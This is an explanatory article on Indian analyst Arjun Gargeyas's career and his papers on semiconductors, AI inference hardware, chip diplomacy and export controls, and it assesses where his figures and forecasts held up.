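# Arjun Gargeyas: career and writing on semiconductors, AI hardware and technology policy

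## Education, posts and publications

Arjun Gargeyas is an Indian electronics engineer turned technology-policy analyst. He writes mainly about semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips, and how India can find a place in an industry that a handful of other countries dominate. He has also written on quantum computing, technical standards and the use of technology in diplomacy. He published most of his papers in 2021 and 2022, when he was a research analyst at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. He then worked on India's digital policy for the G20, the forum of large economies, and later studied public policy at Harvard.

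Most of the public record of his career is in short biographical notes on the websites of organisations that employed him or ran his articles. The notes list his jobs in the same broad order but give very few dates. Some are long out of date, so the same post can be listed as current on one site and previous on another.

### Engineering and first policy jobs

Gargeyas has a bachelor's degree in electronics engineering from RV College of Engineering in Bangalore, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Arjun Gargeyas* page. Neither that page nor any other biography gives the year of the degree.

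He then worked for NVIDIA, the American company whose processors do much of the world's AI computing, and for Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The biography on DIAL's *Arjun Gargeyas* page, which dates from his Harvard years, describes him as starting out as an engineer at the two companies. No biography lists his job titles, dates or projects at either company, so it is unclear how closely his work involved chip design.

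Before joining the Takshashila Institution, Gargeyas also worked at The Dialogue, an Indian technology-policy think tank, and at India's environment ministry. Takshashila calls these jobs "short stints in tech policy" but gives no dates, so they may have come after the engineering jobs or between them.

### Takshashila, 2021 to 2022

Gargeyas held a research post in the Takshashila Institution's High Tech Geopolitics programme from 2021 to 2022, working on semiconductors, quantum technology, technical standards and technology diplomacy. It is his only post for which a biography gives both a start and an end year. Another copy of the institution's *Arjun Gargeyas* page adds cybersecurity and "energy and environment" to his research areas.

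Policy Forum's *Arjun Gargeyas* page describes Takshashila as an independent, non-partisan, non-profit organisation that studies and develops public policy. It also places the institution in Chennai, apparently by mistake, since other outlets that ran his work place it in Bengaluru. Takshashila teaches as well as publishes, and its research ranges from economic policy and Indo-Pacific studies to advanced biology. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page gives its aim in computing as assessing India's strengths and weaknesses and proposing policies that would give the country an advantage. The papers Gargeyas wrote there are therefore advice to the Indian government.

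### The ministry and Harvard

Gargeyas had left Takshashila by the end of 2022. His Takshashila paper *An Indian Approach to Technology Diplomacy* (2022) is dated 18 September. In December the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, published his *India in the Era of ‘Silicon Diplomacy’* (2022), and the author's note describes him as an "IIC-UChicago Fellow" and a former Takshashila researcher. He probably changed jobs in the second half of that year, but think tanks sometimes publish a paper after its author has left, so the September date does not prove that he was still on the staff.

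The International Innovation Corps (IIC) is a programme of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. It recruits graduates from Chicago and from Indian universities and places them in teams inside Indian government bodies, where they spend one or two years on a single development problem, according to Omidyar Network India's *Digital Society* page. Gargeyas was placed at MeitY, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. South Asian Voices' *Arjun Gargeyas* page describes him as "currently working" there. According to the Belfer Center's *Arjun Gargeyas* page, his work included helping to draft technology-policy proposals for India's 2023 G20 presidency. The Hinrich Foundation's *Arjun Gargeyas* page instead lists him as a fellow at the UChicago Center in India, which is compatible with the MeitY placement because the Center is the programme's base. The sources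 used here don't give the fellowship's exact start and end dates.

After working at the ministry, he began a Master in Public Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. In his first year he was also a research assistant at the Belfer Center, the school's research centre for science and international affairs. He worked in its Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program, where he planned to focus on the security implications of digital currencies, AI and autonomous systems. The Belfer Center does not date the appointment, and no other biography gives the year he enrolled.

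While still at Harvard, he became a research fellow at the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL), which advises governments and donors on digital technology. He studied the use of data and digital systems in the move to clean energy. According to DIAL's biography of him, he had "recently" done short stints at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, and at the UNDP, the UN's development agency. The biography gives no dates for the fellowship or the stints, but it is probably later than the Belfer Center's, which mentions neither the OECD nor the UNDP.

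These biographies list no post after Harvard and give no graduation date. They also list no post at Carnegie India, the New Delhi think tank for which Konark Bhandari wrote a closely related article on chips, *Is India “Ready” for Semiconductor Manufacturing?* (2023). Gargeyas is not among the eighteen people on an undated copy of Carnegie India's list of experts.

### Papers and outlets

The Takshashila Institution's *Research* list has twelve items under his name, nine of them written with colleagues. He wrote three papers on semiconductors with Pranay Kotasthane, his most frequent co-author, who chaired the High Tech Geopolitics programme. He also wrote two papers on quantum and advanced computing with Siddharth Bannerjee, and a study of AI hardware in India with Samparna Tripathy and Anup Rajput. Two more papers cover technical standards, including one with Megha Pardhi on how China sets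 its standards.

The list seems to run from newest to oldest, judging by the items with known dates. If it does, his earliest papers there were on COVID-19 vaccine mandates and technical standards, and most of the chip papers came in 2022. The Indian government had approved its first national programme for the chip industry in December 2021, with US$9.78 billion in funding. Two months later, Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to Western sanctions on chip exports, and he wrote a paper about them with Kotasthane and Aditya Pareek.

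Several outlets besides Takshashila carried his work:

- The Observer Research Foundation published the December 2022 brief on chip diplomacy.
- The Hinrich Foundation, which specialises in trade, published a paper on 24 May 2022, Kotasthane and Gargeyas's *Harnessing trade policy to build India’s semiconductor industry*. It argues that trade policy and technology transfer matter as much to a chip industry as subsidies do, and get less attention.
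- The Taiwan-Asia Exchange Foundation included a chapter by Gargeyas and Kotasthane on cooperation between India and Taiwan in a volume of February 2022.
- The *CAPS Journal* ran his article on semiconductors in military technology.
- South Asian Voices, an online magazine, ran a piece on the India–US Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, a programme of cooperation between the two governments.
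- Policy Forum has an author page for him from his Takshashila years.
- The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran three opinion pieces on China.

Gargeyas's newspaper pieces have the least to do with Indian policy. One, on the *South China Morning Post*'s *Arjun Gargeyas* page, is about Beijing's plan for a national computing network, which he expected to help the poorer west of the country catch up, cut carbon emissions and strengthen the armed forces. Another is about the Chinese military's adoption of AI and big data. He was more guarded in the third, *Has China achieved its leap to ‘quantum supremacy’?* He wrote that China had closed the gap with the United States in quantum technology and in some cases moved ahead, but that its machines still made too many errors and had few practical uses, and that the country was short of scientists in the field.

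### How a chip gets made

Nearly all of this writing is for readers who know something about how the chip industry divides its work. A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries an integrated circuit. An advanced one has billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. Making it takes three main stages (design, fabrication and packaging), which often happen in different countries. Gargeyas's December 2022 brief is a serviceable guide to who leads each stage, although its figures are now four years old and a few details need correcting.

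Chipmaking starts with design, in which engineers work out what the circuit has to do and turn that into a detailed layout using licensed electronic design automation (EDA) software. Nobody could place billions of transistors by hand, so a design firm that loses its EDA licences is more or less out of business. The United States leads this stage through companies such as Intel, Qualcomm, NVIDIA and AMD. Many design firms are "fabless", meaning they own no factory and pay a contract manufacturer to produce their chips. Gargeyas attributes all EDA licences to American firms, naming Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. That was slightly out of date even in 2022, because Germany's Siemens had bought Mentor in 2017, though much of the business still operates from the United States.

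A processor also needs an instruction set, the list of basic commands that it can carry out. Software written for one instruction set will not run directly on another, so choosing one ties a chip to the programs already written for it. Arm, a company based in Cambridge, England, licenses the instruction set that nearly all mobile phones use; Gargeyas puts its share of phone processor designs at almost 90 per cent, citing a 2016 news report. RISC-V is the main open alternative. Anyone may build a processor on it without paying a licence fee, which makes it attractive to a country with many chip designers and little intellectual property of its own. But a firm that adopts RISC-V still has to design the processor and needs EDA tools and a factory. Gargeyas describes RISC-V as part of an older open-hardware effort called OpenRISC, but it began separately, at the University of California, Berkeley,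 in 2010.

The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A wafer is a thin polished disc with room for many copies of the same chip. Workers coat it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a photolithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of the circuit onto the coating. Workers then develop the coating to expose parts of the surface and use gases to etch the pattern into the material beneath. The fab repeats this cycle until the circuit is complete, with other steps in between to add material and change its electrical properties. The process takes weeks, and a small fault in any layer can ruin the chip.

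Each generation of this technology is a process node, named in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. Gargeyas's brief ties the number to the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. That was once roughly true, but on recent nodes the number is a marketing label that matches no single dimension of the chip. The newest nodes make up the leading edge, which phones and AI processors need. The trailing edge consists of older, cheaper nodes that are still widely used, for instance in cars. The brief calls trailing-edge products "elementary", which understates their importance, since a carmaker cannot finish a car without its cheap controller chips.

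Taiwan leads fabrication through two contract manufacturers, TSMC and UMC. The brief puts Taiwan's share of world output at over 50 per cent in one place and over 60 per cent in another. The higher figure probably covers only contract manufacturing and leaves out companies that make chips to their own designs, such as Samsung in South Korea. Taiwan leads on either figure. Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race* likewise puts Taiwan, South Korea and Japan at the head of manufacturing, with significant stakes for the United States and the European Union.

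The fabs depend in turn on suppliers in other countries. Japan produces silicon wafers, photoresist, etching gas and some of the machinery. The Dutch company ASML makes photolithography machines and has no competitor for the most advanced kind. Australia mines silica and other minerals used to make the materials. A decision by the Japanese or Dutch government can therefore stop production at a fab in Taiwan.

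In the last stage, workers test the chips, cut the wafer apart and enclose each good chip in a protective case with contacts that connect it to a circuit board. Indian policy papers call this stage ATMP, for assembly, testing, marking and packaging. It needs more labour and less capital than a fab, and newcomers often start there. Taiwan is strong here too. Gargeyas credits that to Foxconn and Wistron, an odd choice, because both mainly assemble finished phones and computers. The island's largest chip packager is ASE.

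India had almost no share of the world chip market when Gargeyas wrote, but it had many engineers in chip design services, many of whom worked for foreign companies. Its labour was also cheap enough to make packaging plants attractive.

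## The 2022 study of AI hardware in India

India had plenty of chip engineers but no commercial fab, so it had to decide which chips to try to make first. In *An AI Hardware Ecosystem in India*, Gargeyas, Tripathy and Rajput (2022) argued for chips that run trained AI models, which they thought were simple enough to make on older process nodes that a newcomer could afford. Most of their argument depends on that claim, which holds up fairly well for small devices such as cameras and sensors but badly for the large language models that most people now mean by AI.

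Gargeyas and colleagues published the study on 26 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is a SWOT analysis, a list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, presented as slides. Most points get a sentence or two, so the format may explain why some questions are left unresolved.

### Training, inference and the chips for each

Training means building an AI model from data, and inference means running the finished model to get answers. The study's example is a self-driving car. During training, engineers show the system millions of images of people, cats and bicycles until it can tell them apart. During inference, the car has to recognise a cyclist on the road at once, with no time to send data to a distant data centre.

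Training therefore takes a lot of memory and computing power and runs at full load for a long time, but developers usually do it only once. Inference handles each piece of data once and happens wherever someone uses the model, so low power use and low price matter more. The authors placed training in the cloud and inference at the "edge", meaning in or near the device that collects the data. They wrote that NVIDIA had a monopoly on training hardware, while inference chips, such as Chinese ones meant for low-cost televisions, were cheap and easy to get.

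They also sorted AI chips by how specialised they are:

| Chip | What it is | Strength | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processing unit (GPU) | A graphics chip that now does many kinds of heavy computation | Very high processing power | Uses a lot of power; programmers must recast problems so that many calculations run at once |
| Field-programmable gate array (FPGA) | A set of logic blocks that the user can reconfigure after installation | Adaptable; high performance per watt | Hard to program; poor at step-by-step and floating-point calculation |
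| Application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) | A custom chip for one application | Best mix of performance and power use | Slowest and costliest to develop; any change means redesigning the silicon |

### Why India should have a policy

The authors gave three reasons for an AI hardware policy. The first was the market's move from general-purpose chips to specialised ones. They cited a forecast that sales of AI-related and application-specific chips would grow from $7.6 billion in 2020 to $57.8 billion by 2026. MeitY had just invited universities and start-ups to develop prototypes of specialised chips under a programme called Chips to Startup.

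Their next reason was cost. Inference chips need less memory, power and expensive licensed design software than training chips, so the authors thought an inference fab would give India more for its money than one making displays or other chips.

The last reason concerned processor design. The authors wrote that RISC-V had no licence fees and that its small instruction set left more room on the chip for AI features, while Arm's designs handled heavy AI work poorly. The Indian government had launched its own RISC-V programme in April 2022.

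The point about fees is sound, but the technical point is weak. Arm also uses a reduced instruction set (its name began as an abbreviation of "Acorn RISC Machine"), so simplicity can't separate the two. Most AI work also runs on dedicated circuits beside the main processor. Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors*, ran the same small image model on an Arm-based chip and a RISC-V chip, both with such circuits. The Arm chip was faster, at 13.7 milliseconds against 42.1, but the RISC-V chip did more than eight times as much computation for the same energy.

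### India's position in 2022

Design talent comes first in the study's list of India's strengths. Every significant foreign chip company had a design house in India, and government programmes trained students in chip design. India also ranked eighth for AI patents from 2002 to 2019, with more than 1,037 patent families (a family covers one invention, however many countries it is filed in). Two start-ups, AlphaICs and QpiAI, had their own instruction sets for AI. The government was offering subsidies for chip fabrication plants and design work.

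Bhandari (2025), in *India’s Semiconductor Mission*, repeats the common figure that India has 20 per cent of the world's chip design workforce, but adds that Indian ownership of the intellectual property "remains elusive".

The study's list of weaknesses is longer. Licences for EDA tools were expensive for start-ups, and without a domestic fab, firms took too long to test chips and bring them to market. A fab would need about 8 million gallons of very pure water a day, uninterrupted electricity and clean air, and the authors doubted that India could adequately provide any of these. Domestic demand was small, so firms would have to export and compete with American and Chinese companies. Low pay for postdoctoral researchers discouraged AI research, and labelled data and GPU clusters were scarce.

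Public funding was also short. The authors put India's planned AI programme at $1 billion, against $5 billion in China and nearly $5 billion in the United States, most of it for defence. They cite a 2016 article for the Indian figure, but it can't be the source, because the government's planning body, NITI Aayog, didn't publish its AI strategy until 2018.

The opportunities they listed included translation between Indian languages, network security, traffic monitoring, medical scans and the detection of crop pests. Farming employed about 40 per cent of Indian workers but produced only 20 per cent of GDP, so there was much room to raise its productivity. These are reasons to use AI, but they don't require Indian chips, since a hospital can read its scans with an imported one. The slides have much less on why the chips should come from India.

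The main threat was competition. American firms dominated GPUs, FPGAs and EDA tools, and China was close behind in output.

### The four recommendations

The study gave first priority to a fab for inference chips at 45 nm or older, perhaps as a public-private partnership. Fabs for older nodes need less investment and can start production sooner, and the government's 2021 package already offered money for fabs between 28 and 65 nm.

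They also wanted the government to fund open-source hardware design, and suggested ARYABHAT-1, an Indian Institute of Science design for analogue AI chips, which compute with continuous signals instead of ones and zeros. This recommendation is somewhat muddled. It concerns training hardware, which the rest of the study advises India to leave alone for now. They also cited Triton, a language from OpenAI, as an alternative to NVIDIA's CUDA, but programmers use both to write software for existing chips, not to design new ones.

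Another proposal was to widen two existing subsidy schemes. The design scheme would also cover AI chips and programming languages for parallel computing. The compound semiconductor scheme would also fund AI-related research on gallium nitride and silicon carbide, which are common in power electronics. The last proposal was to cooperate with the United States and the Quad, partly to gain access to research on training hardware.

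Six months later, Takshashila repeated all four recommendations in *AI Race Must Not Overlook AI Hardware* (Upadhyaya and Kotasthane 2023), which credited the study and was written for readers new to ChatGPT. Kotasthane had commented on a draft of the study. The brief still recommends a fab for inference chips, which it describes as low-cost, but omits the study's reference to the trailing edge.

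### Whether older nodes are enough

Gargeyas and colleagues contradict themselves about which nodes inference chips need. Under opportunities, they call trailing-edge nodes "satisfactory" for these chips. Under weaknesses, they write that firms making future AI hardware, for inference as well as training, will eventually use nodes below 28 nm and need advanced packaging, and that India was at an early stage in both. They may have meant that older nodes were good enough in 2022 but would not be later. Even then, the recommendation would be hard to defend, because a fab takes years to build and then needs customers for decades.

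As evidence that older nodes suffice, they named three makers of FPGAs at 40 to 55 nm: Gowin, Shenzhen Pango and Efinix. (They call all three Chinese, but Efinix is based in California.) For this they cited *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Older transistors are larger, slower and use more power, so the electricity bill soon outweighs any saving on the chip. Khan and Mann estimated that using older AI chips costs at least ten times as much overall, and thought inference could lead to similar overruns. Elsewhere, CSET has said that only chips at 12 nm or below are suitable for training and running cutting-edge neural networks.

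Khan and Mann were writing about cutting-edge systems, though, not devices like doorbell cameras. According to Capogrosso and colleagues, most edge devices have to stay below about 200 milliwatts, and they run models small enough to do so. *RISC-V Based TinyML Accelerator for Depthwise Separable Convolutions in Edge AI* (2025) describes an accelerator that would occupy 1.19 square millimetres at 40 nm and draw about 252 milliwatts. Those figures come from design software, not a finished chip, and exclude the processor core that would sit next to the accelerator. Even so, they put a 40 nm chip close to the power limit for most edge devices.

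Many commercial products, however, already use processes more advanced than 45 nm. Nordic's nRF54 chips for wireless devices use 22 nm, and BrainChip's Akida, a low-power AI chip for wearables, uses 28 nm. A 45 nm fab in India could probably have sold some inference chips, but mostly cheap ones in a market with many suppliers.

### What language models changed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory, so speed depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver them. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give a simple upper limit on this speed for a single user, which is the memory's bandwidth divided by the model's size.

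A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. NVIDIA's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which would allow at most 24 tokens a second, though the model is too big to fit on one H100. AMD's Alveo U280, an FPGA card with fast memory, would allow about three tokens a second. Inference also needs memory for a running record of the text so far. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that record would take up 69 gigabytes in one model with 7 billion weights, about five times the size of the model.

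Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that inference in data centres used to run on one chip. Language models now need many chips with fast links between them, and each chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has become more expensive while ordinary memory has become cheaper. Microsoft's inference chip, described in *Maia 200* (2026), uses TSMC's 3 nm process and has 216 gigabytes of HBM.

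Inference has grown, but not on cheap chips with modest needs. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole. By Epoch AI's figures, a single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts at full load. That is about 5,000 times the ceiling for a typical edge device. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

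Even if memory sets the speed, older transistors would be of limited help. Before a model begins its answer, it has to process the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and older chips use more energy per calculation. HBM also has to sit right beside the processor, which requires advanced packaging that India lacked. Running the model on a phone doesn't help a 45 nm fab either. Patel and Singh report that flagship phones can now run models of up to about 4 billion weights, but those phones use leading-edge processors.

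The 2022 study repeated a forecast from McKinsey's *Artificial-intelligence hardware* (December 2018) that AI chips could bring in about $67 billion by 2025, almost 20 per cent of all chip demand. Gartner (2026) put total chip sales in 2025 at $793 billion, with AI chips of all kinds making up nearly a third, or roughly $260 billion. AI processors alone passed $200 billion. The two firms may not count the same products, but the forecast was low by a factor of three or four, and NVIDIA's sales alone were almost double the forecast figure.

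That strengthens the authors' case that AI hardware deserved a policy. It gives little support to the fab they proposed, because so much of the money went to leading-edge processors and the memory attached to them. McKinsey had expected ordinary central processors to keep half of the data-centre inference market in 2025. If that had happened, a modest inference chip would have looked like a much better investment.

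### Regulation and military buyers

Gargeyas and his colleagues treat AI governance as a factor in chip sales. The threats they list include other countries' laws protecting privacy against certain uses of AI, and the possibility that India might prohibit AI in some applications or sectors. They expected such rules to narrow the market and deter companies. They also list India's lack of a data protection, ethics and standards framework as a weakness, because it discouraged people from adopting AI and therefore from buying the hardware. These points are compatible, since a company can want clear rules but fear strict ones, but Gargeyas and his colleagues don't say which rules India should have.

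They list the armed forces under opportunities, as a customer with "guaranteed procurement". The uses they mention include drones, detecting infiltration across the border, and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Here they cite a RAND report subtitled *Ethical Concerns in an Uncertain World*, but they raise no ethical concerns themselves.

The authors give their view of an industry and its customers. They don't discuss whether advanced AI could be dangerous or how anyone might control it, so the slides are not evidence that Gargeyas opposes safety rules or supports autonomous weapons.

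India has since filled part of the gap in its rules. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, and MeitY published a paper on AI governance in November 2025. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) lists the MeitY paper among several government papers on AI.

### India in 2025 and 2026

The India Semiconductor Mission had approved ten projects by August 2025, four of them on one day that month. Bhandari's account from that time includes a packaging plant worth more than $2.75 billion by the American memory maker Micron, and others in Assam and Odisha. The largest project is a $10 billion fab at Dholera in Gujarat, which Tata Electronics is building with PSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer.

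Tata plans to run the Dholera fab on nodes from 110 nm down to 28 nm. This would give India a trailing-edge fab much like the one in the study, although it will make many kinds of chips and not only those for AI. The study probably didn't lead to the fab, because the subsidy scheme came first. The authors also expected future AI chips to use nodes below 28 nm, which are outside the fab's planned range.

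The government instead chose to buy AI computing capacity. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.3 billion), including about ₹4,568 crore for computing capacity. The goal was 10,000 GPUs, and by late 2025 India had assembled around 38,000, which greatly reduced the shortage of GPU clusters described in the study.

Other weaknesses listed in 2022 lasted longer. Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, argued that the government had concentrated on hardware and, to some extent, Indian-language models while neglecting talent, data and research. Sarvam, a well-funded Indian AI start-up, had to train its models on synthetic data because it could not get enough good Indian data. Almost 20 per cent of India's top AI researchers stayed in the country in 2022, up from nearly none in 2019.

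Bhandari returned to the subject of hardware in July 2026, complaining that most of the government's recent papers on AI treat computing power as something to procure, never to manufacture. He argued that a foreign government can restrict what India buys, and that a public scheme to share GPUs with small firms still has to pay world prices for them. He considered the Semiconductor Mission the better model because it "simply delivered".

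That praise was early, since by his own account the Micron and Assam plants were only close to commercial-scale production, and the news from Dholera was a memorandum of understanding with ASML. Buying had the advantage of giving India tens of thousands of working GPUs in less than two years, and no fab planned in India could make an equivalent chip.

Bhandari wants India to make a part that the rest of the industry will need, rather than GPUs. His main candidate is advanced packaging, where he thinks American export controls would interfere less. India could begin with interposers, the thin layers of wiring that connect a processor to the memory beside it. These need only a 65 nm process, which Bhandari thinks India could "easily" set up. He gives no costs and names no customers, so this may be optimistic. But an interposer fab could sell to the makers of the most advanced AI chips instead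 of competing with them, as a maker of 45 nm inference chips would have to.

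## The case for chip alliances over self-sufficiency

Any fab in India will depend on imported machines and chemicals, and on a foreign partner to teach its engineers the manufacturing process. Gargeyas started from that dependence in *India in the Era of ‘Silicon Diplomacy’*, his December 2022 brief for the Observer Research Foundation. He argued that India should use diplomacy to win a secure place in an international supply chain rather than try to make everything itself. His case against self-sufficiency is strong, but he says much less about why the United States, which dominates the industry, would let India become hard to replace.

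### The argument

No country controls every stage of chipmaking, so Gargeyas thinks any drive for complete self-sufficiency is futile. Even Taiwan and the United States focus on what they do best and rely on agreements with other governments for the rest. He concludes that India should specialise in one part of the supply chain until other countries depend on it, while partners provide money, technology and access to markets.

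China's experience supports the first part of this. Its main state chip fund raised about 140 billion yuan ($22 billion) after 2014, and a second fund of roughly 200 billion yuan followed in 2019. Yet TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast that plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, would make $33.6 billion worth of integrated circuits in 2025, equal to about 18 per cent of the $183 billion Chinese market.

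Partial self-reliance is more achievable than full self-sufficiency. China holds roughly 30 per cent of the world market for older chips, according to Rhodium Group figures reported by DW. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that the country's share of the memory-chip market had risen from 0.6 to 5 per cent in four years. So even if a country can't make all its chips at home, it still has to decide how much to spend on making the ones it needs most.

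Gargeyas had put the point more carefully nine months earlier. *The Semiconductor Question in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (Gargeyas, Pareek and Kotasthane, 2022) claims that no country could take over the whole process "without incurring significant public and private costs". On this view, self-sufficiency is possible but expensive, and a government that fears war or sanctions may decide to pay for it.

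### The Quad, Chip 4 and the US–EU council

Kotasthane (2021), in *Siliconpolitik*, had already proposed a chip partnership among the Quad countries (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) in April 2021, because each was strong in a different part of the industry. That September the Quad's leaders announced a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative to map their capacity, find weak points and make supplies more secure. Gargeyas expected the United States to contribute chip design and software, Japan materials, Australia minerals such as gallium and indium, and India engineers. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, were outside the group.

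A rival grouping, Chip 4, would have included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not India. News reports in March 2022 said Washington had proposed it to hold back China's chip industry. Gargeyas thought the four could cover all the main stages of production, but he saw China's buying power as a large obstacle. China imported $350 billion of chips in 2021, and its biggest suppliers were the United States and South Korea.

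South Korea had the most to lose. The Diplomat's *The Chip 4 Alliance Might Work on Paper, But Problems Will Persist* (2022) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong took around 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, and that Samsung and SK Hynix had large memory plants in China. Beijing had already punished South Korean businesses once, after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American anti-missile system. Beijing could not easily do the same with chips, because American controls had left Chinese firms more dependent on South Korean suppliers.

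Fortune (2024) warned that chipmakers coordinating their business at their governments' request could break competition law in countries outside the group. Chip 4 was still officially a proposal when Tech Wire Asia published *Is there really a Chip 4 Alliance?*

The US–EU Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, had narrower aims. The two sides would share their plans for chip investment to avoid outbidding each other with subsidies, and would build an early-warning system for shortages. Gargeyas expected Europe to concentrate on chips for cars and the United States on the most advanced chips. He used the council to argue that subsidies aimed at national self-sufficiency are "counterproductive and futile". His argument reads rather too much into the council, since both sides were planning large subsidies and mainly wanted to keep them from conflicting.

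### A projection of China's market share

To show why other countries were worried, Gargeyas wrote that China's share of world chip sales would rise from "the current 4 percent to 17.4 percent" if its sales grew by 30 per cent a year for three more years. This arithmetic is wrong, because three years of 30 per cent growth would multiply sales by about 2.2. A 4 per cent share would reach only 8.8 per cent, or less if the world market also grew.

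The projection comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body for American chipmakers. SIA's *China’s Share of Global Chip Sales Now Surpasses Taiwan’s* (2022) dates the figure of about 4 per cent to five years earlier. China's share was already 9 per cent in 2020. Gargeyas had paired the old share with the new forecast.

| Year | China's chip sales | Share of world sales |
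|---|---|---|
| Five years before SIA's article | $13 billion | 3.8% |
| 2020 | $39.8 billion | 9% |
| 2024, as SIA projected in 2022 | $116 billion | 17.4% |
| 2024, as SIA later reported | About $28 billion | 4.5% |

SIA's own wording is slightly confusing. Three years of 30 per cent growth would take $39.8 billion to about $87 billion, and a fourth year would bring it near $116 billion. SIA had no sales data for 2021 yet, so it probably assumed similar growth that year and counted the three years from there.

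China fell far short of the projection. Companies headquartered there had 4.5 per cent of the $630.5 billion in world sales in 2024 (SIA, 2025), down from 7.2 per cent in 2023 (SIA, 2024). A drop from $39.8 billion to $28 billion would be strange for an industry building so many plants, so SIA may have changed which sales it counts. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* gives American companies 50.4 per cent in 2024 and 53.4 per cent in 2025, their highest share since 1984.

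The brief's talk of Chinese "hegemony" was exaggerated. Gargeyas calls China the industry leader because 19 of the 20 fastest-growing chip companies were Chinese, but a fast-growing company can still be small. Elsewhere he calls China's chip industry "fledgling". China is strongest in older chips, where its new plants are pushing prices down. Gargeyas wanted India to start with those chips, so the falling prices are bad for India.

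### Chips as a tool of sanctions

Governments also use the supply chain to hurt their rivals. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, control the sale of more than 150 semiconductor products and 20 types of chipmaking equipment. The United States can add its own controls under a 2018 law. The Trump administration introduced measures against China in May 2019 and May 2020, and the Biden administration kept them, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. In October 2022, Biden also required a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China, including sales by foreign companies that used American technology.

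These sanctions targeted advanced chips and the means of making them, and ordinary trade went on, though Gargeyas wrote that they "effectively stop all American chip technology from reaching China". American companies had just over half of China's $185 billion chip market in 2024, according to SIA figures. Gargeyas also wrote that in 2020 Washington had ordered American firms and the Dutch machine maker ASML to stop supplying Chinese chip companies. Yet by his own account, China became the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment over the next two years.

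Russia felt the full effect of such controls after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Any company in the world that used American technology to make chips needed a licence to sell them to Russia, which the US government refused by default. A month into the war, Gargeyas and colleagues reviewed Russia's alternatives. Its best production line had reached only 65 nm. TSMC had stopped delivering the processors that Russian firms designed. Russia bought about 70 per cent of its chips from China, but Chinese manufacturers used American technology too and risked sanctions themselves.

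They expected Russia's telecoms, space and defence industries to suffer most, and the country to become more dependent on China. Cutting Russia off cost the sellers almost nothing because it bought less than 0.1 per cent of the world's chips. China buys more than a quarter, which helps to explain why American controls on China have been narrower.

Gargeyas and his colleagues also considered whether the war would stop chip production elsewhere. Ukraine was a leading supplier of neon, and Russia of palladium, a metal used to coat and finish chips. Iceblick, a company with plants in Odesa and Moscow, produced 65 per cent of the world's neon in 2020. They thought the effect would be minimal in the short run, because chipmakers had looked for other suppliers after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* was more pessimistic,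 noting that at least two of Ukraine's three main producers had shut down.

Chip production did continue, so the paper's forecast was about right, but one of its reasons was wrong. The paper said that chipmakers could etch wafers with chlorine- and fluorine-based gases instead of neon. But they need neon mainly for the lasers in photolithography machines, which print the pattern before etching begins, so a different etching gas doesn't replace it.

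Indian plants had been making Russian-designed chips for GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, and near the end of the paper the authors warned that the American rules might stop this trade. The same would apply to a future Indian fab full of American equipment, so the more American technology India gets through its alliances, the more of its chip exports Washington can block. Gargeyas notes in the December brief that American controls can cut other countries off from materials and equipment, but he doesn't consider what would happen if India were one of them.

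### What Gargeyas recommended

His main proposal was a Quad Semiconductor Resilience Fund. It would pay for a fab in each member country to make chips for an emerging industry such as AI, quantum computing, electric vehicles or 5G. It would also pay for a research centre in each country's speciality: equipment in Japan, materials in Australia and chip design in India. The fund would also cover import duties on machines and licence fees for EDA software.

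Gargeyas doesn't say how large the fund should be or who would pay into it, which matters because fabs are so expensive. Four new fabs also fit poorly with his argument that countries should specialise. Using a joint fund to pay India's import duties is even odder, because Japan and Australia would be helping to pay taxes that India sets and could lower itself.

The brief also recommends closer links with the EU and Taiwan. The EU had only two trade and technology councils, with the United States and India, and Gargeyas wanted chips to be central to the one with India. He dates that council to 2021, but cites a press release from April 2022. He also suggested that India persuade Taiwan to build a cheap trailing-edge fab in India and send packaging and design work there.

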